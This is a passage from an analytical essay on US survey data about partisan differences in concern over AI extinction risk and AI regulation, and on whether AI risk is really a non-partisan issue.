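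The five-point difference is within the margin of error of about seven points, but the question is a poor test of what people fear. It combines a claim about danger with a demand on Congress, so anyone who accepts either half may agree. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which pushes agreement in both parties towards the top of the scale and leaves little room for a gap.

AIPI also asked the same voters, over the same two days, whether they were more excited about growth in AI or more concerned about its risks. They were noticeably divided on this question, though close to unanimous about losing control of AI. 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were somewhat or mostly concerned. The difference was larger for "mostly concerned", which 40% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose, and the margin of error for that 12-point gap is about 9.5 points.

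### Date or wording

Grouping the results by question type and then by date makes it easier to separate the two explanations. A minus sign means Republicans gave the answer more often.

| Type | Date | Pollster and answer | Dem. | Rep. | Party gap | Margin on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | July 2023 | AIPI: concerned about AI as a threat to the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 | 7 |
| Concern | March 2025 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 38% | 35% | +3 | 10 |
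| Concern | Feb.–March 2026 | YouGov: concerned about "a technology" ending it | 46% | 37% | +9 | 8 |
| Concern | March–April 2026 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 52% | 48% | +4 | 10 |
| Concern | June 2026 | AIPI: more concerned than excited | 61% | 52% | +9 | 10 |
| Likelihood | September 2026 | Politico: at least a moderate risk to humanity (Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | +10 | 7 |
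| Seriousness | September 2026 | YouGov: risks of AI "very serious" | 53% | 29% | +24 | under 10 |
| Choice from a list | August 2025 | YouGov: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% | −6 | 7 |

Democrats and Republicans answer most alike when asked directly how concerned they are about AI threatening human survival, at least up to April 2026. Democrats worry more when the question covers technology or the risks of AI in general. In September, Harris voters were also more likely than Trump voters to see a real chance of extinction. Republicans were more worried on only two questions, AIPI's 2023 question about concern and YouGov's 2025 list, and both differences may be due to chance.

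Wording must matter, because the gap varies widely among questions asked at the same time, even of the same people. It ranged from five to 12 points within AIPI's June poll and from nine to 21 within Annenberg's summer survey of particular areas.

The partisan gap also depends on when people were asked, as a question about confidence in AI shows most clearly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely moved from 46%. YouGov's extinction question shows a similar change by ideology. In 2023, worry was three points higher among conservatives than liberals, but in the September 2026 figures it was 17 points higher among liberals.

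Six surveys in 2026 compared Democrats with Republicans, or Harris voters with Trump voters, on some worry about AI or technology. This count includes each Annenberg panel member's views only once. All six surveys found more worry on the Democratic side. If the two sides did not differ, six surveys would all lean the same way only about one time in 32.

On this evidence, the date of a poll better explains which party worries more, and the wording better explains the size of the gap. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the likelihood and seriousness questions with party figures come only from September 2026, and the list questions only from 2023 and 2025. If YouGov repeated its August 2025 list today and Republicans still chose AI more often, the likely reason would be that the list ranks AI against climate change. If Democrats now chose AI more often, the likely reason would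 be the change since 2025.

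## From equal worry to a non-partisan issue

Campaigners cite poll results by party to argue that AI risk is a non-partisan issue, so politicians from both parties can act on it. That conclusion could be wrong even if Democrats and Republicans worry equally, because they may want different things done about the risk or may not care enough for it to affect their vote.

### Who makes the claim

In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported equal worry alongside a statement from the institute's director, Daniel Colson, that Americans had reached a "broad consensus". Colson meant that Americans agreed policymakers should decide what path AI takes, which is different from fearing extinction. The same release shows a party difference on regulation. Voters overall favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one, but Republicans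 favoured it by only two to one.

In 2024, TIME described a "startling level of bipartisan consensus on AI policy" in another AIPI poll. In each party, 75% preferred a careful approach over racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The figures match the description, but the careful option meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people in either party would reject.

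The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote in an April memo that people across parties agree that AI must be regulated. It cited a Gallup poll in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. This is a fair use of the poll because both the claim and the poll question are about rules.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) quotes Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst there, as saying that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". His reason is that majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little. They do, but the share is larger among Democrats (77%) than among Republicans (53%).

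In a June 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". They interviewed people in October 2025, so the claim describes opinion eight months before the report. Their summary mistakenly gives the Republican figure for risk, 84.2%, as the share of Republicans who expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society. Their table puts that share at about 76%, almost the same as for Democrats, which supports their claim better.

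| Date of statement | Source | What the party figures measure | Dem. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AIPI | Some concern about AI as a threat to the human race | 75% | 78% |
| 2024 | TIME, on an AIPI poll | Preferring a careful approach to a race | 75% | 75% |
| April 2026 | Public Citizen, on a Gallup poll | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Spring 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
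| June 2026 | Eom and colleagues | AI at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |

Only the AIPI figures from 2023 are about human extinction. Democrats and Republicans are closest on questions about risk and on a choice that favours caution, and furthest apart on what the government has done.

The argument from figures like these to a non-partisan issue has four parts:

1. Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to a similar degree.
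2. Their worry is a real opinion, not an answer made up for a pollster.
3. People who worry alike want similar policies.
4. AI risk is therefore non-partisan, and proposals to reduce it can win support from both sides.

### Whether the worry is equal and real

Outside YouGov, the best evidence of equal worry comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults in June 2025, enough to detect a gap of about four points between the parties.

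But the two parties were moving in opposite directions. Since 2023 the Republican figure had fallen from 59% to 50%, while the Democratic figure, which was 31% in 2021, had risen from 46% to 51%. Pew polled at about the time the two figures crossed, so the equality it found gave little reason to expect equality a year later. By September 2026 liberals were well ahead of conservatives on YouGov's extinction question.

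It is harder to settle whether the worry is a real opinion. Sceptics of the 2023 polls argued that answers made up on the spot are easily swayed and do not affect how people vote. The usual reply is that most people have no settled beliefs about most subjects. Even a quick answer may show how the public will react once the issue is prominent.

Later surveys partly test how well the early answers predicted opinion. By early 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67% had used it in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In April 2026, 45% were concerned about AI ending humanity, one point below the 2023 figure. The early answers predicted the overall level well, but concern had dipped in between, so some of the match may be luck.

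The 2023 polls predicted the political pattern badly. Slightly fewer liberals than conservatives were concerned that year, and nothing in that result pointed to the 19-point rise among liberals that followed. People who had not yet heard a party line on AI could not show how they would answer after hearing one. The reply to the sceptics therefore holds for how much people worry, but not for whether liberals and conservatives worry equally, and the non-partisan claim depends on equal worry.

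### Whether similar worry leads to similar policy

In 2023, Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried but still differed on some AI policies. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that support for a pause on some AI research did not vary by party, but that Democrats were keener on a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. People who thought extinction from AI more likely were also more likely to support the pause, but the link between that belief and support for regulation was weaker and not robust. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern among politicians, whose views in surveys from 2022 and 2023 differed by party more on AI policy than on AI's effects. The difference among the public was probably modest, since AI Impacts reviewed polls in 2023 and judged support for regulation to be similar in both parties.

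The title of Pew's 2025 article contrasts equal concern with differing "views on regulation", a phrase that is easy to misread. The question, from a separate survey in March 2025, was about whom people trusted to regulate AI, not how much regulation they wanted. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

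YouGov (2026) asked about policy directly in its poll of 31 March–2 April:

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be more regulated | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| – of which "much more" | 57% | 43% | 48% |
| Support federal government blocking state AI laws | 21% | 29% | 43% |
| Oppose it | 50% | 40% | 28% |
| Not sure about blocking | 30% | 31% | 28% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by six points on more regulation in general, which is within that gap's margin of error of about eight points. The parties take opposite sides on blocking state laws, and the 22-point gap in support is far larger than its margin of error of about nine points.

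Since 77% of Republicans want more regulation and 43% support blocking state AI laws, at least 20% must hold both views. They may prefer one national law to fifty different ones, which is coherent and not necessarily lenient. But a campaigner who tells a Republican legislator that voters of both parties want AI regulated hasn't told them how their voters want them to vote on state AI laws, a question Congress has faced.

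Agreement looks stronger on particular safety measures. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities of both parties backed five proposals then before Congress. This is better evidence than answers to a bare question about regulation, because respondents also considered the argument that regulation may harm innovation, and many found it persuasive. The research firm Engagious (2026) similarly found that conservatives in focus groups in August 2026 distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", while some liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them.

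However, majorities of both parties can support a policy without supporting it equally. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. That would be enough support for a politician in either party to justify backing the policy, but the parties still differ by 12 points on a policy aimed fairly directly at severe risks.

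### Whether voters care enough

Support from both sides matters less to politicians if few people vote on the issue. In *The Argument*'s mid-2026 poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain adds that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in 18, which is hard to distinguish from one in 13 given rounding. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people made AI a political priority, which is also a reason to doubt how firmly they believed it.

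The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has evidence on the other side. In its poll *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, 76% of voters and 71% of Republicans preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI to one who favours a hands-off policy, and 73% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue for them. But the poll asked people to choose between candidates on AI alone, whereas candidates in an election also differ on prices, immigration and much else. The answers to each question also add up to 100%, so AIPI either didn't offer "not sure" as an answer or left out the people who chose it.

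The issue is a low priority now, but that could change. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. An AI disaster could have a similar effect. But abortion is one of the most partisan issues in the country, so the comparison gives little reason to expect AI to stay non-partisan.

The same tension appears in legislatures. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the parties cooperated at first, partly because neither owned the issue, but that cooperation became harder as AI was tied to existing party disagreements, lobbying became more organised and proposals grew stronger. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and the findings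 may not apply to voters. Still, campaigners need AI to become prominent and want strong rules, and agreement between the parties tends to weaken under those conditions.

### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

When the first YouGov crosstabs appeared in 2023, one reader on an online forum joked that there was "still time to polarize" AI risk, and another guessed that it would eventually become a liberal issue. The gap that YouGov found in September 2026 could have arisen because people took cues from party leaders, because liberals distrusted the administration, or because different people came to call themselves liberal.

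The case for cues begins with the executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order clarified where each political camp stands. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, had polled voters three times between June and November 2025 and reported that voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed blocking state laws. By April 2026, more Republicans in YouGov's poll supported blocking them than opposed it. The timing is consistent with cues, but the two organisations may have worded their questions differently, and that alone can change people's answers on a subject about which three in ten are unsure.

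Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap was only one point for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans, but does not test this.

The share of Republicans who fear extinction from AI rose from 35% in March 2025 to 48% in April 2026, though it should have fallen if they were simply following Trump. Conservatives were also about as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023. Republican leaders have sent mixed signals. NOTUS obtained a party strategist's memo warning Republicans in Congress that banning AI regulation could alienate voters. In another survey by the Institute for Family Studies, Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive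 of candidates who would regulate AI companies. Cues from leaders may have stopped conservative concern from rising further, but they did not visibly reduce it.

Liberals' views were the ones that changed, so distrust of the administration is a more plausible explanation. People may fear a dangerous technology more when they think the wrong people are in charge of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point party gap in early 2026 on whether the government *had done* too little to regulate AI. Less than two weeks after that survey ended, YouGov found a gap of only six points on whether AI *should be* more regulated. The party groups differ slightly between the two polls, but the contrast suggests that Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the government's record than about the need for rules. Pew's trust figures support this interpretation, as does the reversal in party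 confidence in AI that Rutgers found between 2024 and 2026.

This explanation has two problems. YouGov found no clear party gap on extinction in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, so distrust must have taken time to affect that fear. And in 2018, also under Trump, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, according to survey evidence that Jacobson and colleagues cite. Perhaps distrust of a president spreads to a technology only once people associate the two. Liberals may then be reacting against Trump's support for AI, which would make distrust and cues parts of the same explanation.

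To separate them, a pollster would have to tell a random half of respondents where Trump stands before asking everyone about extinction. None of the polls described here did this. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) came closest when it told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main backers of a bill to block state AI laws, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. But it told all the Democrats the same thing, and it asked about a bill rather than fear of extinction.

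Changes in who calls themselves liberal probably explain less. If concern among people who were already liberal in 2023 had stayed at 42%, newcomers would have to make up about a third of today's liberals to bring the figure to 61%, even if every newcomer were concerned. A change that large in three years is unlikely.

Liberals could also have become more worried because AI began to threaten the jobs they tend to hold. *The Politics of AI* (2026) shows that Democrats' greater use of AI at work mostly reflects their education and occupations, not their politics. However, that study is about AI use, and the worry in question is about extinction, not unemployment. Axios suggests young people's anxiety about entry-level jobs as another possible cause, since younger voters lean left. But in YouGov's April 2026 poll, adults under 30 were no more concerned about extinction than those 65 and over,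 so youth is unlikely to explain the liberal figure.
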